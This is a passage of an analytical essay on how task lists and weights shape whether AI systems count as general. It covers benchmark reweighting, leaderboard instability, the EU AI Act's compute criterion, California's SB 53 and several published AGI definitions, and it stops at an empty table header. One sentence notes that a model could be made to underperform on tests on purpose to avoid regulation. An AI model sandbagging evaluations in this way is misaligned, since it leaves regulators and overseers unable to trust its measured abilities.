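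Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, objects to the equal weights because they treat a lack of memory as no more basic a defect than a lack of speed. A system that scores 90% on speed and 0% on memory storage gets nine points for its speed, but Reynolds doubts that a system that retains nothing between sessions can be generally intelligent. Doubling the weight of memory storage to 20%, and reducing the other nine weights equally, would lower GPT-5's total from 57% to 50.7%. The drop is modest given how serious the objection is, because an average lets strengths in other domains make up for the missing one.

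Changing how the scores are combined has a larger effect. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) notes that Hendrycks and colleagues use the arithmetic mean. A geometric mean, which multiplies the ten scores and takes the tenth root, would be zero for both models because each has a zero for memory storage, so it would show none of GPT-5's progress over GPT-4.

Equal weights are also less neutral than they appear, because they depend on how we divide abilities into domains, and the equal-weighting rule doesn't specify that division. Three of the ten domains concern memory. If we merged them and weighted the resulting eight domains equally, memory's combined weight would fall from 30% to 12.5%, and the total scores would rise to 64.6% for GPT-5 and 28.8% for GPT-4. If we instead kept the memory domains separate and split mathematics into algebra, geometry and calculus, memory's combined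 weight would fall to 25%.

None of this changes the verdict that GPT-5 is not an AGI under this definition. An average of scores capped at 100% reaches 100% only if every score with a positive weight is 100%, so reweighting the ten domains cannot turn a failure into a pass unless it removes a domain altogether. The weights affect how close a system seems to be to AGI, but whether it qualifies depends on the list of domains and the standard for full marks. If Hendrycks and colleagues had set the pass mark at 60%, their choice of weights would have determined whether GPT-5 passed.

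### When tasks disagree about the ranking

GPT-4 and GPT-5 are easy to rank because they came out two years apart. Leaderboards often compare models that are much closer together. Zhang and Hardt (2024), in *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks*, tested how easily such rankings change. They compared a benchmark to an election in which the tasks are voters and the models are candidates.

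For seven benchmarks that rank models by average score, researchers calculated what would happen if random labels replaced some of a task's correct ones. This shrinks the expected differences between models on that task but keeps their order, so it affects the overall ranking in the same way as giving the task less weight. The researchers then searched for the combination of changes that disturbed the ranking most, allowing a task's influence to fall to 1% of its original level, and lower in some cases.

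Zhang and Hardt also measured how much the order of the models differed between tasks, on a scale from 0 for identical orders to 1 for random ones. The table gives their results for three language benchmarks. The last column shows the largest change in any one model's rank as a share of the greatest possible change.

| Benchmark | Disagreement between tasks | Pairs of models that changed order | Largest move by one model |
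|---|---|---|---|
| SuperGLUE | 0.13 | 12% | 33% |
| GLUE | 0.16 | 11% | 72% |
| OpenLLM | 0.82 | 54% | 86% |

The more the tasks differed in how they ranked the models, the more the overall ranking could change. The correlation between this disagreement and the share of reversed pairs was 0.96 across a set of benchmarks that included artificial ones, such as a random benchmark and one that repeated a single task 100 times. The repeated task is an extreme case of dominance, since each model does at least as well as those below it on every copy. Reweighting the copies never changes the ranking, but the benchmark doesn't test generality because it contains only one distinct task. A benchmark that covers more kinds of ability is likely to produce more disagreement, and therefore a ranking that depends more on the weights.

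These figures come from a search for the most damaging weights, which few people would choose by accident. But milder changes also had large effects on OpenLLM. When every task had to keep at least half its influence, 13% of pairs could still change order, and one model could move about 45 places in a list of 100. Zhang and Hardt suggest that OpenLLM was unusually unstable partly because its tasks were so varied and almost anyone could submit a model. They also used only the 100 highest-ranked of its thousands of models, and small changes can easily reorder models with similar averages.

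Some benchmarks instead rank models by how often they beat one another, and adding a model can change how the others rank. In an example from Zhang and Hardt, three models are compared on nine tasks, and the first two tie with ten wins each. A fourth model is then added, which the second model beats on all nine tasks and the first beats on only six. The second model now leads by 19 wins to 16, although the original three models rank in the same order as before on every task. On more than half of eleven such benchmarks tested, adding weaker models could move one of the leading models by at least half the possible range. Average scores don't have this problem, because adding a model doesn't change the other models' averages.

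In *Beyond Arrow*, Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues (2026) found similar instability when they combined several ways of scoring the same task. They used data on 23 language models and the 57 subjects of MMLU, a multiple-choice test. On high-school world history, they ranked 15 models by their average position on accuracy, speed and length of output. Adding Llama 2, which was less accurate than all 15, moved Claude 3 Opus from third place to fifth, behind two models it had previously outranked. They found such reversals in 44 of the 57 subjects.

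Comparing each pair of models by a majority of the three measures can also fail by producing a cycle. On formal logic, GPT-4 beat Qwen1.5, Qwen1.5 beat GPT-3.5, and GPT-3.5 beat GPT-4, so there was no overall order. Gordienko and colleagues identified conditions that rule out such cycles. One is that the models can be arranged in a line so that, on each measure, models rank lower the further they are from the top one in either direction. This condition held for all 57 subjects in 1,426 (41%) of the 3,486 combinations of models and measures they examined. Whether a ranking is stable therefore depends on the tasks and systems, and researchers can check its stability before publishing it.

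### An index that changed its tests

Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, publishes a widely used Intelligence Index that averages the results of several tests. The company changed the tests repeatedly in 2026, partly because leading models were close to the maximum score on some of them. It then rescored the same models, so we can see how the changes affected their scores.

The largest drop came early in the year with version 4.0. The Decoder reported that the best score fell from 73 to 50. The website Aigazine reported the individual scores under the previous version. The table combines these figures with scores that Artificial Analysis published between June and September.

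| Model | Earlier score | Later score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 73 (version 3.0) | 50 (version 4.0) |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 73 (version 3.0) | 48 (version 4.0) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 70 (version 3.0) | 49 (version 4.0) |
| Claude Fable 5 | 60 (version 4.1) | 50 (version 4.3) |
| Claude Opus 5 | 63 (version 4.1.1) | 51 (version 4.3) |

With a pass mark of 60, all five models would have counted as general before the changes and none afterwards. The rankings moved much less. Gemini 3 Pro went from three points ahead of Claude Opus 4.5 to one point behind, but Claude Opus 5 stayed ahead of Claude Fable 5. GPT-5.6 Sol remained behind Claude Fable 5, although the gap grew from about one point in July to three in September. Claude Opus 5 fell from first place to third only because two newer models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, overtook it.

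In August, Artificial Analysis changed the models that grade some answers and updated a banking test, but reported that the rankings remained largely consistent. The September updates made the index harder. One of the new tests, GDP.pdf, has questions about long professional documents, and an answer gets credit only if it meets every criterion. The highest-scoring model, GPT-6 Astra, scored 33.2% on it.

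Version 4.3 also contains a tie that depends on the weights. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra both scored 53 overall, but Claude Fable 5.1 did better on AA-Briefcase and SciCode, while GPT-6 Astra did better on a test of business workflows and on Terminal-Bench 4.0, which tests work at a computer's command line. GPT-6 Astra led on Terminal-Bench 4.0 by 59.1% to 52.0%, so someone who cares mainly about command-line work has a clear reason to choose it despite the tie.

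Artificial Analysis gave the knowledge work, coding, science and general categories 25% each in version 5.0. Raschka (2026) lists the weights of the individual tests and warns that a difference between scores from two versions can reflect changes in the tests as well as in the models. If we treat a revised test as the same task, the total-variation distance between versions 4.3 and 5.0 is 0.30, so the bound allows a model's score to change by up to 30 points with no change in the model. If we treat a revised test as a new task, the distance is 0.80 and the bound allows a change of up to 80 points.

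Raschka also gives category scores for one model, Mistral Large 4, in early November 2026. It scored 40.6 on knowledge work, 18.9 on coding, 13.0 on science and 31.7 on general, for a total of 26.0. Version 4.3 had given 30% each to general and to agents, the category closest to knowledge work, and 20% each to coding and science. Applying those weights to the new category scores raises the total to 28.1. Returning to the old weights would therefore change this model's score by about two points, whereas replacing tests lowered the scores of the five models in the table by 10 to 25 points.

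## Which tasks existing laws and published definitions count

Artificial Analysis publishes its tests and their weights, so anyone can recalculate its index with different weights. Lawmakers and companies seldom specify tests or weights when they define general AI. They still distinguish general systems from others, and their wording and examples show roughly which tasks they had in mind.

### The EU's definition

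Article 3(63) of the European Union's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, defines a general-purpose AI model as one that displays "significant generality", is "capable of competently performing a wide range of distinct tasks", and can be built into many other systems. Companies that place such a model on the EU market must document it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine them up to 3% of annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026.

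The Act doesn't list tasks, weight them or set a pass mark, and it doesn't define "significant generality". Its recitals, the explanatory notes before the articles, give some guidance. Under recital 98, a model should count as general if it has at least a billion parameters and was trained on a large amount of data using self-supervision at scale (learning to predict some parts of the data from others). Recital 99 gives large generative models as a typical example, because they can flexibly produce text, audio, images or video. The EU amended the Act in July 2026 through a regulation known as the Digital Omnibus, but the summary in Mondaq's *EU AI Act News* (2026) mentions no change to this definition.

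More detail comes from the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025). The Commission decided that it was not feasible to list the tasks a general-purpose model must perform. It adopted an "indicative criterion" with two parts instead. A model should count as general-purpose if

- its training used more than 10²³ floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic arithmetic steps of a computer, and
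- it can generate language as text or audio, images from text, or video from text.

The criterion allows exceptions in both directions. A model that meets it is still not general-purpose if it lacks significant generality or can't competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. A model that doesn't meet it is general-purpose if it has both qualities. The guidelines include several examples of models trained with 10²⁴ FLOP, ten times the threshold:

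| What the model's training was for | Meets the criterion, according to the Commission | General-purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Broad range of text from the internet | yes | likely |
| Transcribing speech | yes | no |
| Reading text aloud | yes | no |
| Increasing the resolution of images | yes | no |
| Filling in damaged parts of images | yes | no |
| Generating music from prompts and lyrics | yes | no |
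| Generating sound effects | yes | no |
| Playing chess or video games | no | no |
| Modelling weather or physical systems | no | no |

Each "no" in the last column assumes that the model can competently do only a narrow set of tasks. The entries for the two image-editing models are puzzling. The Commission says these models meet the criterion because they can generate images, but the criterion mentions only images generated from text.

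The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. But the European Commission will base its enforcement on the guidelines, and it listed no revised version on its publication page in May 2026.

### Where the guidelines choose tasks

In six of the nine examples, the criterion and the final verdict disagree. The Commission reaches the verdict by judging how many distinct tasks the model can perform, which the criterion was supposed to make unnecessary. The answer depends on how finely we divide tasks, as it did when we merged or split the ten domains of *A Definition of AGI*. The Commission treats transcribing speech as one narrow task, although the speech could be a lecture, a court hearing or a phone call in any of a hundred languages. It also treats generating music as narrow, yet it says that text-to-image models may be general-purpose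 because their wide range of visual outputs can serve a wide range of distinct tasks. A music model can also produce a wide range of outputs, from lullabies to advertising jingles. The Commission might have a good reason to divide pictures into more tasks than songs, but it doesn't give one.

The choice of output types raises the same issue. The Commission says that models can use language to communicate, store knowledge and reason, and that no other type of output brings such a wide range of capabilities. This is plausible, but comparing how many tasks language covers with how many, say, protein sequences cover requires at least a rough list of tasks. Other governments also rely on output types. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) found that most definitions describe what a model produces and that few capture generality. "Generative AI"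 was the defined term in 27 definitions, and "general-purpose AI" in only eight.

The compute threshold depends on a choice of models. The Commission based it on the compute developers typically use to train a model with about a billion parameters on a large amount of data. An earlier working paper had proposed a threshold of about 10²² FLOP, according to Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025). The Commission explains in a footnote that its original examples included several models below 10²³ FLOP, but it raised the threshold because it considered these models unrepresentative, as academic groups and non-profits had trained them for research only. The Commission could not have determined from the compute figures which models it should use. The hospital faced a similar choice between sampling its staff's queries and its patients' questions.

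It would go too far to say that the criterion conceals a particular task distribution. Take the two systems from the previous section, S, which scores 0.99 on games and 0.05 on everything else, and L, which scores 0.50 and 0.80. Suppose S is a game-playing network and L is a language model, both trained with 10²⁴ FLOP. The criterion includes L and excludes S. Suppose we wanted to reach the same result with a generality score and a pass mark of 0.60:

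- S passes if 0.05 + 0.94w ≥ 0.60, so games need at least 58.5% of the weight.
- L passes if 0.80 − 0.30w ≥ 0.60, so games can have at most 66.7% of the weight.

Any weight on games below 58.5% therefore gives the same verdict as the criterion. Someone who gives games 5% and someone who gives them 50% can both accept that verdict, but someone who gives them 70% can't. People don't have to agree on exact weights to use the criterion, but its verdicts still conflict with some weights a person might hold.

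### Why a regulator might use compute anyway

The Commission concedes that compute is "an imperfect proxy for generality and capabilities". It chose compute partly because many companies must work out whether the rules apply to them, and a simple check limits the burden. For many language models, the guidelines approximate training compute as

C ≈ 6 × P × D,

where P is the number of parameters and D the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training data. A company with 3.8 billion parameters and 3.3 trillion tokens gets 6 × 3.8 × 10⁹ × 3.3 × 10¹² ≈ 7.5 × 10²² FLOP. It can do this calculation before training starts, without running a single test.

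Predictability matters in regulation because benchmark scores are unstable. The best models' scores fell by 10 to 25 points when Artificial Analysis replaced its tests, but the amount of compute their developers had used did not change. A company can also train its model to do well on a known benchmark, or to do badly on purpose to avoid regulation, whereas it would have to falsify records to lie about compute. People can agree on a model's number of parameters and tokens without agreeing on whether chess matters more than translation.

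Whether a model meets the threshold can still be disputed when its compute is close to it. The Commission accepts an estimate if the provider believes it is accurate to within 30% of the reported figure. A company whose model actually used 1.1 × 10²³ FLOP could therefore report 0.9 × 10²³ in good faith, because the difference is 22% of the reported figure. This margin is small compared with the range of compute in use, which extends from the threshold to more than a hundred times as much.

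Compute is also related to what models can do. Burden and colleagues, whose test is described below, found that larger models score higher on almost every ability, but that the gains slow considerably beyond a certain size.

### Errors in both directions

Even so, compute can rank models differently from other plausible signs of generality. In the Commission's estimates for eight unnamed models, a language model with 3.8 billion parameters falls below the threshold, at 7.5 × 10²² FLOP of training compute. Another with only 600 million parameters exceeds it, at 1.3 × 10²³ FLOP, because its developers trained it on 36 trillion tokens. Recital 98 suggests the opposite classifications, since only the first model has at least a billion parameters. The first model would also have met the compute threshold if its developers had trained it on about a third more text.

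A compute threshold also misses abilities that a model gets from another model. In distillation, developers train a small model on the outputs of a larger one, which can pass on much of the larger model's skill with little compute. The guidelines don't require them to count the compute that went into the larger model. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) raised a related problem with the Act's higher threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP, above which the law presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" and places further duties on its provider. Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, get some of their ability from computation after training, which a training threshold doesn't count.

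The output-type condition leads to a different kind of error. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (Qureshi, Griffith and colleagues, 2026) examines a family of protein models that can generate new protein sequences, predict protein structures, design sequences to fit a given structure and label protein functions. None of these outputs is human language, so ESM3 doesn't meet the criterion however much compute its developers used. Qureshi and colleagues judged that ESM3 could make four of the seven steps towards a biological attack easier. They call this judgment subjective, and cite other researchers who think such tools are unlikely to add much real-world risk. But under the Act only a general-purpose model can have systemic risk, so if ESM3 is too narrow to count as one, the duty to assess that risk doesn't apply.

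Qureshi and colleagues also argue that even the smallest ESM3 model exceeds the compute threshold tenfold. But under the Commission's formula, their own figures of 1.4 billion parameters and 771 billion tokens give about 6.5 × 10²¹ FLOP, well below the threshold. The largest version has 98 billion parameters, and the same number of tokens would give about 4.5 × 10²³. The smallest model therefore seems to fail both the compute and language parts of the criterion, while the largest seems to fail only the language part.

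Whether ESM3's exclusion is an error depends on what counts as a distinct task. A biologist would say that predicting a protein's shape and inventing a new protein are different tasks, which used to need different tools, but someone who divides tasks by profession would count both as protein science. The Act doesn't specify whether range within one field is enough to make a model general-purpose. The legislators included biological sequences among the input and output types that the Commission can consider when it designates a model as having systemic risk, which suggests that they had biological models in mind. But the Commission can designate only models that already count as general-purpose.

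The criterion also includes models it arguably shouldn't. Besides transcribers and music generators, a weak language model can qualify, because the criterion doesn't measure how well a model performs. The exceptions can correct these errors, since a provider can argue that its model lacks generality and the Commission can decide that a model below the threshold has it. But such an argument requires a judgment about tasks, so the criterion is easy to apply and predictable mainly for models whose status nobody would dispute.

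### Testing abilities instead

The Commission also considered measuring generality directly. Burden, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for General-Purpose AI Model Categorisation*, proposed a method in a study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre. They began with 14 abilities from earlier research and kept the four they thought most relevant:

- attention and search
- comprehension and expression
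- conceptualisation, learning and abstraction
- quantitative and logical reasoning.

Burden and colleagues acknowledge that other selections of abilities would be defensible. Theirs leaves out memory, planning, vision and social interaction, among others. This choice greatly affects the weights. *A Definition of AGI* drew on the same psychological theory but gives memory 30% of the total.

The method tests a model with questions rated by how much of each ability they demand. The model's score for an ability is the difficulty level at which it answers half the questions correctly, leaving out questions that demand more of some other ability. This improves on averaging raw test results, because a score of 80% on easy questions no longer counts for more than 60% on hard ones. But the method is expensive. Burden and colleagues recommend calibrating the levels to the share of people who can solve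 each question, and directly confirming that only one person in 100,000 can solve a question would mean testing about 100,000 people, so they suggest extrapolating from easier questions.

They then averaged the scores of 15 models and tried different pass marks. Eight models qualify as general-purpose at a pass mark of 3.0 or 3.5, four at 4.0, and only OpenAI's o1 at 4.5. Using a geometric or harmonic mean, both of which penalize weak areas more heavily than the ordinary average, doesn't change these counts, because most models had fairly even scores. GPT-3.5 Turbo, which powered ChatGPT in 2023, averages 2.30 and fails at all of these pass marks. A version of Meta's Llama with about a billion parameters averages 1.61. One of the Commission's eight examples is a language model of that size, with estimated training compute more than six times the threshold.

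Burden and colleagues observe that a pass mark of 4.0 seems to match what users and experts intuitively consider general-purpose, though they don't prescribe any pass mark. They give GPT-4o as an example, although its average in their results is only 3.90. Intuition is a reasonable way to check a test, but relying on it means deciding which models are general and then choosing a pass mark to fit. Someone who thought GPT-3.5 Turbo was obviously general-purpose would choose a pass mark of 2.30 or lower.

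### California's definition

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) became law in September 2025. It defines a foundation model as an AI model that is trained on a broad data set, designed for generality of output, and adaptable to a wide range of distinctive tasks. The law doesn't list these tasks or specify how wide the range must be.

California's definition differs from the EU's in two ways that could affect specialist systems. The EU definition requires a model to perform many tasks competently, while California's requires only that it be adaptable to them. A model with mediocre results on every task could therefore qualify in California if further training would improve them. California's definition also includes the designers' purpose, so a model that turned out to be useful for many tasks by accident might not qualify, even if it had the same abilities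 as one that did.

California's law defines a "frontier model" as a foundation model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, a thousand times the figure in the Commission's criterion for generality. This threshold is added to the three conditions for a foundation model and can't replace them, so a chess network trained with 10²⁷ operations would not be a frontier model. The law therefore doesn't treat compute as evidence of generality, but developers and courts still have to interpret "a wide range of distinctive tasks" for any very large specialist model. No model of ESM3's size comes near the threshold, so for now this question rarely comes up for biology models.

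### Chollet's definition

Researchers have had more freedom than legislators to make their choice of tasks explicit. François Chollet, the AI researcher who created the programming library Keras, did so in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019). He defined intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires skills over a stated scope of tasks, taking into account its prior knowledge, its experience and how difficult it is to generalize from that experience. In simplified form,

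intelligence over a scope = average over its tasks of [weight × skill × generalization difficulty / (priors + experience)].

Suppose two programs reach the same skill on a task of the same difficulty, and both start with 10 units of relevant built-in knowledge. One needs 10 units of experience and the other needs 90. The first therefore uses 20 units in total and the second uses 100, so the first counts as five times as intelligent on this task. A chess engine whose programmers built in all its skill gets little or no credit, because it doesn't have to generalize from anything.

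The denominator in Chollet's formula addresses the complaint that developers can produce skill at any single task with enough data or hand-written rules. The formula still needs a weight for each task, and Chollet treats the value of a task as subjective. Two people can therefore use the formula correctly and rank the same systems differently, as they could with Goldfeder and colleagues' measure of how fast a system learns. Chollet's measures of prior knowledge and generalization difficulty also depend on a reference machine, because they use program length.

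Chollet accepted the no-free-lunch result that no system is better than another over a uniform distribution of all problems, but argued that the tasks relevant to our universe are not distributed uniformly. He thought a scope covering every possible task would be unhelpful, and proposed measuring general intelligence over the range of tasks that humans can deal with. His test, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, uses small coloured grids and is supposed to require only knowledge that people acquire very early, such as how objects behave, counting and basic geometry. This makes comparisons with people fairer, but it would put a system built around other kinds of knowledge at a disadvantage, which Chollet accepted as a consequence of choosing a human scope.

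### Google DeepMind's levels

*Levels of AGI* (Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2023) rates performance and generality separately. Its table has five levels of performance above "No AI". "Emerging" means equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person. "Competent", "Expert" and "Virtuoso" mean at least the 50th, 90th and 99th percentile of skilled adults, and "Superhuman" means better than everyone. The table has a narrow column for a clearly scoped task or set of tasks, and a general column for a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills.

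This arrangement puts Stockfish at the superhuman level of the narrow column, so nobody has to decide whether its skill at chess makes up for its inability to do anything else. When the paper came out, Morris and colleagues placed ChatGPT at the lowest AI level of the general column and left every level above it empty.

The two columns don't specify how many tasks make a system general. AlphaZero, another DeepMind system, learned chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi, and appears in the narrow column. Three board games seem clearly too few, but Morris and colleagues left open which tasks a benchmark for the general column should include and what proportion a system must master. A system reaches a level of general performance by reaching the relevant percentile on most cognitive tasks, so the level measures breadth and depends on which tasks are listed. For example, a system that could do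 only office work might complete all the tasks on a list of sixty office tasks. If forty kinds of board game were added, it would complete 60% of the list, which still counts as "most". If eighty were added instead, it would complete 43% and fail.

Morris and colleagues give physical tasks no weight in their scheme. They thought physical abilities could make a system more general but shouldn't be required. They compare a system with people who have the relevant skill, so a system that translates from Latvian is compared with people who know Latvian. A comparison with all adults would make almost any translation system look exceptional.

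### OpenAI's Charter

OpenAI's 2018 Charter defines artificial general intelligence as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This comes closer than the other definitions to weighting tasks, because wages and prices already put a value on work. It also covers physical labour, so a system that outperformed people at every computer task might meet the top standard of *Levels of AGI* and still fall short of the Charter's.

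"Most" can have several meanings, however. Imagine an economy with 100 workers:

| Occupation | Workers | Annual pay each | Total pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Care workers | 60 | €20,000 | €1.2 million |
| Office staff | 30 | €50,000 | €1.5 million |
| Lawyers | 10 | €200,000 | €2.0 million |

A system that outperforms the office staff and the lawyers, but not the care workers, covers two of the three occupations and 74% of total pay, but only 40% of the workers. OpenAI could call it an AGI if it counted occupations or pay, but not if it counted workers. Unpaid work, such as looking after one's own children, doesn't count if value means pay.

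The system itself can also change weights based on pay. Suppose companies start using it, and pay for office and legal work falls by 80% while care workers' pay stays the same. Office and legal work is then worth €0.7 million out of €1.9 million, or 37%. The system no longer outperforms people at most economically valuable work, although it is as capable as before. Fixing the weights at an earlier year's wages would prevent this, but someone would have to choose the year.

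## Who should choose the tasks used to classify a specialist system

Classifying a specialist system as narrow or general requires a list of tasks, and whoever writes the list has a large influence on the result. Stockfish would look general on a list of twenty kinds of chess problem and useless on a list of twenty office tasks. OpenAI's Charter doesn't specify which work counts as economically valuable, but in 2025 the company released a test built on a list of such work. The list used to classify a system could come from a developer, a regulator, records of what people use AI for, a panel of experts, or an adversarial tester who looks for the tasks on which the system could do the most harm.

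### Developers

To choose the tasks for *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), OpenAI started with the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US gross domestic product. Within each sector, it took the mostly digital occupations with the highest total pay. OpenAI had GPT-4o label every task in a US government database of occupations as digital or not. An occupation counted as mostly digital if at least 60% of its tasks were digital, with more weight given to relevant, important and frequent tasks. This left 44 occupations, whose workers together earn $3 trillion a year.

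Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience then wrote 30 tasks for each occupation, 1,320 in total, based on their own work. Each task takes an expert seven hours on average. To score a model, other professionals from the same occupation compare its work with a human expert's without knowing which is which. OpenAI released 220 of the tasks. Of the seven models OpenAI tested on these in 2025, the best was Claude Opus 4.1, made by its competitor Anthropic, whose work graders rated as good as the expert's or better 47.6% of the time.

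This is a good case for letting developers choose the tasks. Few others would pay for comparisons that take more than an hour each, and a test on which a competitor came first was clearly not designed only to make OpenAI look good. OpenAI also published its reasons, so anyone can question them. The tasks leave out manual work and anything that depends on personal data, proprietary software or talking to other people. A company that makes warehouse robots would probably not have left out all physical work. An occupation whose tasks are 59% digital gets no weight. OpenAI used pay to select occupations but not to weight them. Each of the 44 occupations supplies five of the 220 released tasks, so a plain average gives each of them 2.3% of the weight, however much its workers earn.

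The greater danger is that a developer can see the results before deciding which to publish. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) examined Chatbot Arena (later LMArena). Visitors to this website enter a prompt, compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for one. The paper found that a few companies could test many versions of a model privately and publish only the best score. Meta tested 27 versions before it released Llama 4, and Google tested ten in early 2025, while academic laboratories tested none in the same period.

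Reporting only the best of several versions raises scores even when the versions are equally good. Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of one model, which scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models ranked between them. Each score had a margin of error of about 20 points, which suggests a standard error of about 10. The best of 27 identical copies would then score about 20 points too high on average. Scores vary more when the versions differ, and two versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097. The paper gives inconsistent figures for the gain in its simulations, about 100 points for 10 versions in one place and about 50 points for 20 in another. Several of the researchers work at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard, but the bias follows from chance and selection alone. It applies equally to a developer that runs 27 tests and reports only the most favourable one.

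### Regulators

A regulator doesn't sell the systems it classifies, and it can hold every company to the same rule. Its main difficulty is writing a rule simple enough for companies to apply in advance. The European Commission decided against listing tasks and relied mainly on training compute and output types, so its criterion doesn't cover protein models such as ESM3.

A regulator that tested abilities directly would still have to decide how much ability is enough. In the study that tried this for the Commission, raising the pass mark from 3.0 to 4.5 reduced the number of models classified as general-purpose from eight to one. Legislators have the authority to set a threshold, and companies may prefer a settled one to an ideal one, but it can stay in force long after the systems have changed.

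### Records of use

If tasks are chosen by counting what people ask AI systems to do, nobody has to imagine which tasks matter. Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues (2025) found in *How People Use ChatGPT* that practical guidance, seeking information and writing made up nearly 80% of ChatGPT conversations. The study used 1.5 million conversations, according to OpenAI's *How people are using ChatGPT*. Programming made up only 4.2% of messages in June 2025, according to a summary from Harvard's D3.

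Other records give very different figures. In *Who Defines "Best"?*, Jung, Lee and colleagues (2026) sorted 135,634 LMArena comparisons by topic and found that about 30% concerned software and AI. The Decoder's *Anthropic's new data shows AI skill builds over time* reports that coding made up 35% of a sample of one million Claude conversations from February 2026. The three sources define their categories differently, but that is unlikely to explain a gap this large.

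Suppose a system scores 0.90 on programming and 0.60 on everything else:

| Source of the weights | Weight on programming | Generality score |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 4.2% | 0.613 |
| LMArena | 30% | 0.690 |
| Claude | 35% | 0.705 |

With a pass mark of 0.65, the system is general by the standards of LMArena and Claude users but not by those of ChatGPT users.

Task weights based on a single product also change as its users change. PPC Land's *Experienced Claude users succeed 10% more and the gap is widening* reports that coursework fell from 19% to 12% of conversations on Claude's website. The fall was 12 percentage points in countries where students were on holiday and 5 points where they weren't. An advertisement during the Super Bowl had also brought in many casual users. The sample covered only one week, 5 to 12 February, according to Anthropic's *Economic Index March 2026 Report* (2026).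 Anthropic's *Economic Index June 2026 Report* (2026) explains that the company now samples more often. This will make seasonal changes easier to see, but someone must still decide whether a school holiday should affect a system's generality score.

Some user prompts are also poor tests. Jung and colleagues found more than 1,000 LMArena prompts that were only greetings, and voters still picked a winner 79% of the time. Another 205 prompts asked how many times the letter r appears in "strawberry". Rarer tasks with quite different results had little influence on the overall ranking. None of the eight Claude models in the data was in the overall top 20, but three were in the top five for data processing and analysis.

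Records of use have a more basic problem for specialist systems, because people use a specialist system for what it does well. Everyone who opens Stockfish wants to analyse chess, so weights from Stockfish's own users put 100% on chess, and the engine passes easily. The same would happen with a weather model or a tax calculator. The records must therefore come from a wider group of people, and the choice of group largely determines the weights.

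### Expert panels

Experts can include tasks that nobody yet asks an AI system to do, and they can judge whether two tasks are different. OpenAI had professionals in each occupation write the tasks, and each task went through five human reviews on average. But when two professionals compared the same finished work, they agreed only 71% of the time. Experts will probably agree less about how much weight to give biology relative to accountancy.

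Combining their opinions is difficult if each expert only ranks the subjects by importance:

| Expert | Most important | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | biology | coding | law |
| Ben | coding | law | biology |
| Clara | law | biology | coding |

Two of the three put biology above coding, two put coding above law, and two put law above biology, so majority voting produces no overall order. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1950 that other voting rules can't fully escape such problems. He considered rules that turn any set of individual rankings of three or more options into one consistent ranking, put A above B if everyone does, and decide between A and B using only how people rank those two. The only such rules let one person decide everything.

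The theorem covers every possible set of rankings, and real rankings may be more orderly. But Gordienko and colleagues treated measures such as accuracy and speed as the voters and found at least one cycle in 51 of MMLU's 57 subjects.

A panel can avoid cycles by assigning numerical weights. The generality score is linear in the weights, so averaging the experts' weights gives the same result as averaging their individual scores. However, averaging rewards exaggeration. Suppose four experts think biology deserves 10% of the weight and a fifth thinks it deserves 40%. The average is 16%, but if the fifth expert claims to want 100%, it rises to 28%. The median stays at 10% either way, but it also ignores the fifth expert's sincere opinion.

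Haghtalab, Procaccia and colleagues (2026), in *Pluralistic Leaderboards*, study how to protect such minorities when people rank models. In their example, 60% of users rank six models in the order a, b, c, d, e, f, and the other 40% rank them in reverse. The standard method puts a, b and c on top, which are the minority's three least favorite models. Haghtalab and colleagues propose choosing the top k models so that no excluded model is preferred to all of them by more than about 1/k of users. In the example, 40% of users prefer f to all of the top three, which is more than a third, so f should move up. In a simulation based on LMArena votes, the standard ranking broke this rule for the top four and top five in some settings, while the new methods satisfied it throughout.

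This works because a top three can reflect more than one opinion, which a single verdict of "general" or "narrow" cannot. A divided panel could publish both verdicts with the weights behind each, but a law that imposes duties on "general" systems needs one answer. Someone also has to appoint the panel, and that choice matters because five biologists and five employers could produce very different lists even if both groups followed a flawless procedure.

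### Adversarial testers

All the approaches so far tend to give rare tasks little weight. United Nations University's *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use* reports the volume of messages in its title. If one in a million of those messages asked for help with a serious crime, there would be about 2,500 such requests a day. If tasks were weighted by how often people ask for them, switching from always refusing these requests to always helping would change the system's average score by 0.000001.

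An adversarial tester looks for the most harmful tasks that a system makes easier, however rare those tasks are. The examination of ESM3 for biological risk took this approach. A test of office work would have found nothing, because ESM3 doesn't write reports or answer emails.

A determined tester can find some harmful use for nearly anything, including a search engine or a chemistry textbook, so the tester has to compare what people can do with the system to what they can do without it. A tester who finds no harmful use may have overlooked the right task. Even a perfect search would only show how dangerous a system is, not how general it is, since a narrow system can be very dangerous and a general one could be fairly harmless.

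### A chess engine, a DNA model and a coding model

The table gives the likely verdicts for three specialist systems: a chess engine such as Stockfish; Evo 2, a biological foundation model that analyses and generates DNA sequences; and a model that its developer sells for coding but built from a general language model. These verdicts are based on what each system can take in and produce, not on test results.

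| Chooser and list | Chess engine | Evo 2 | Coding model |
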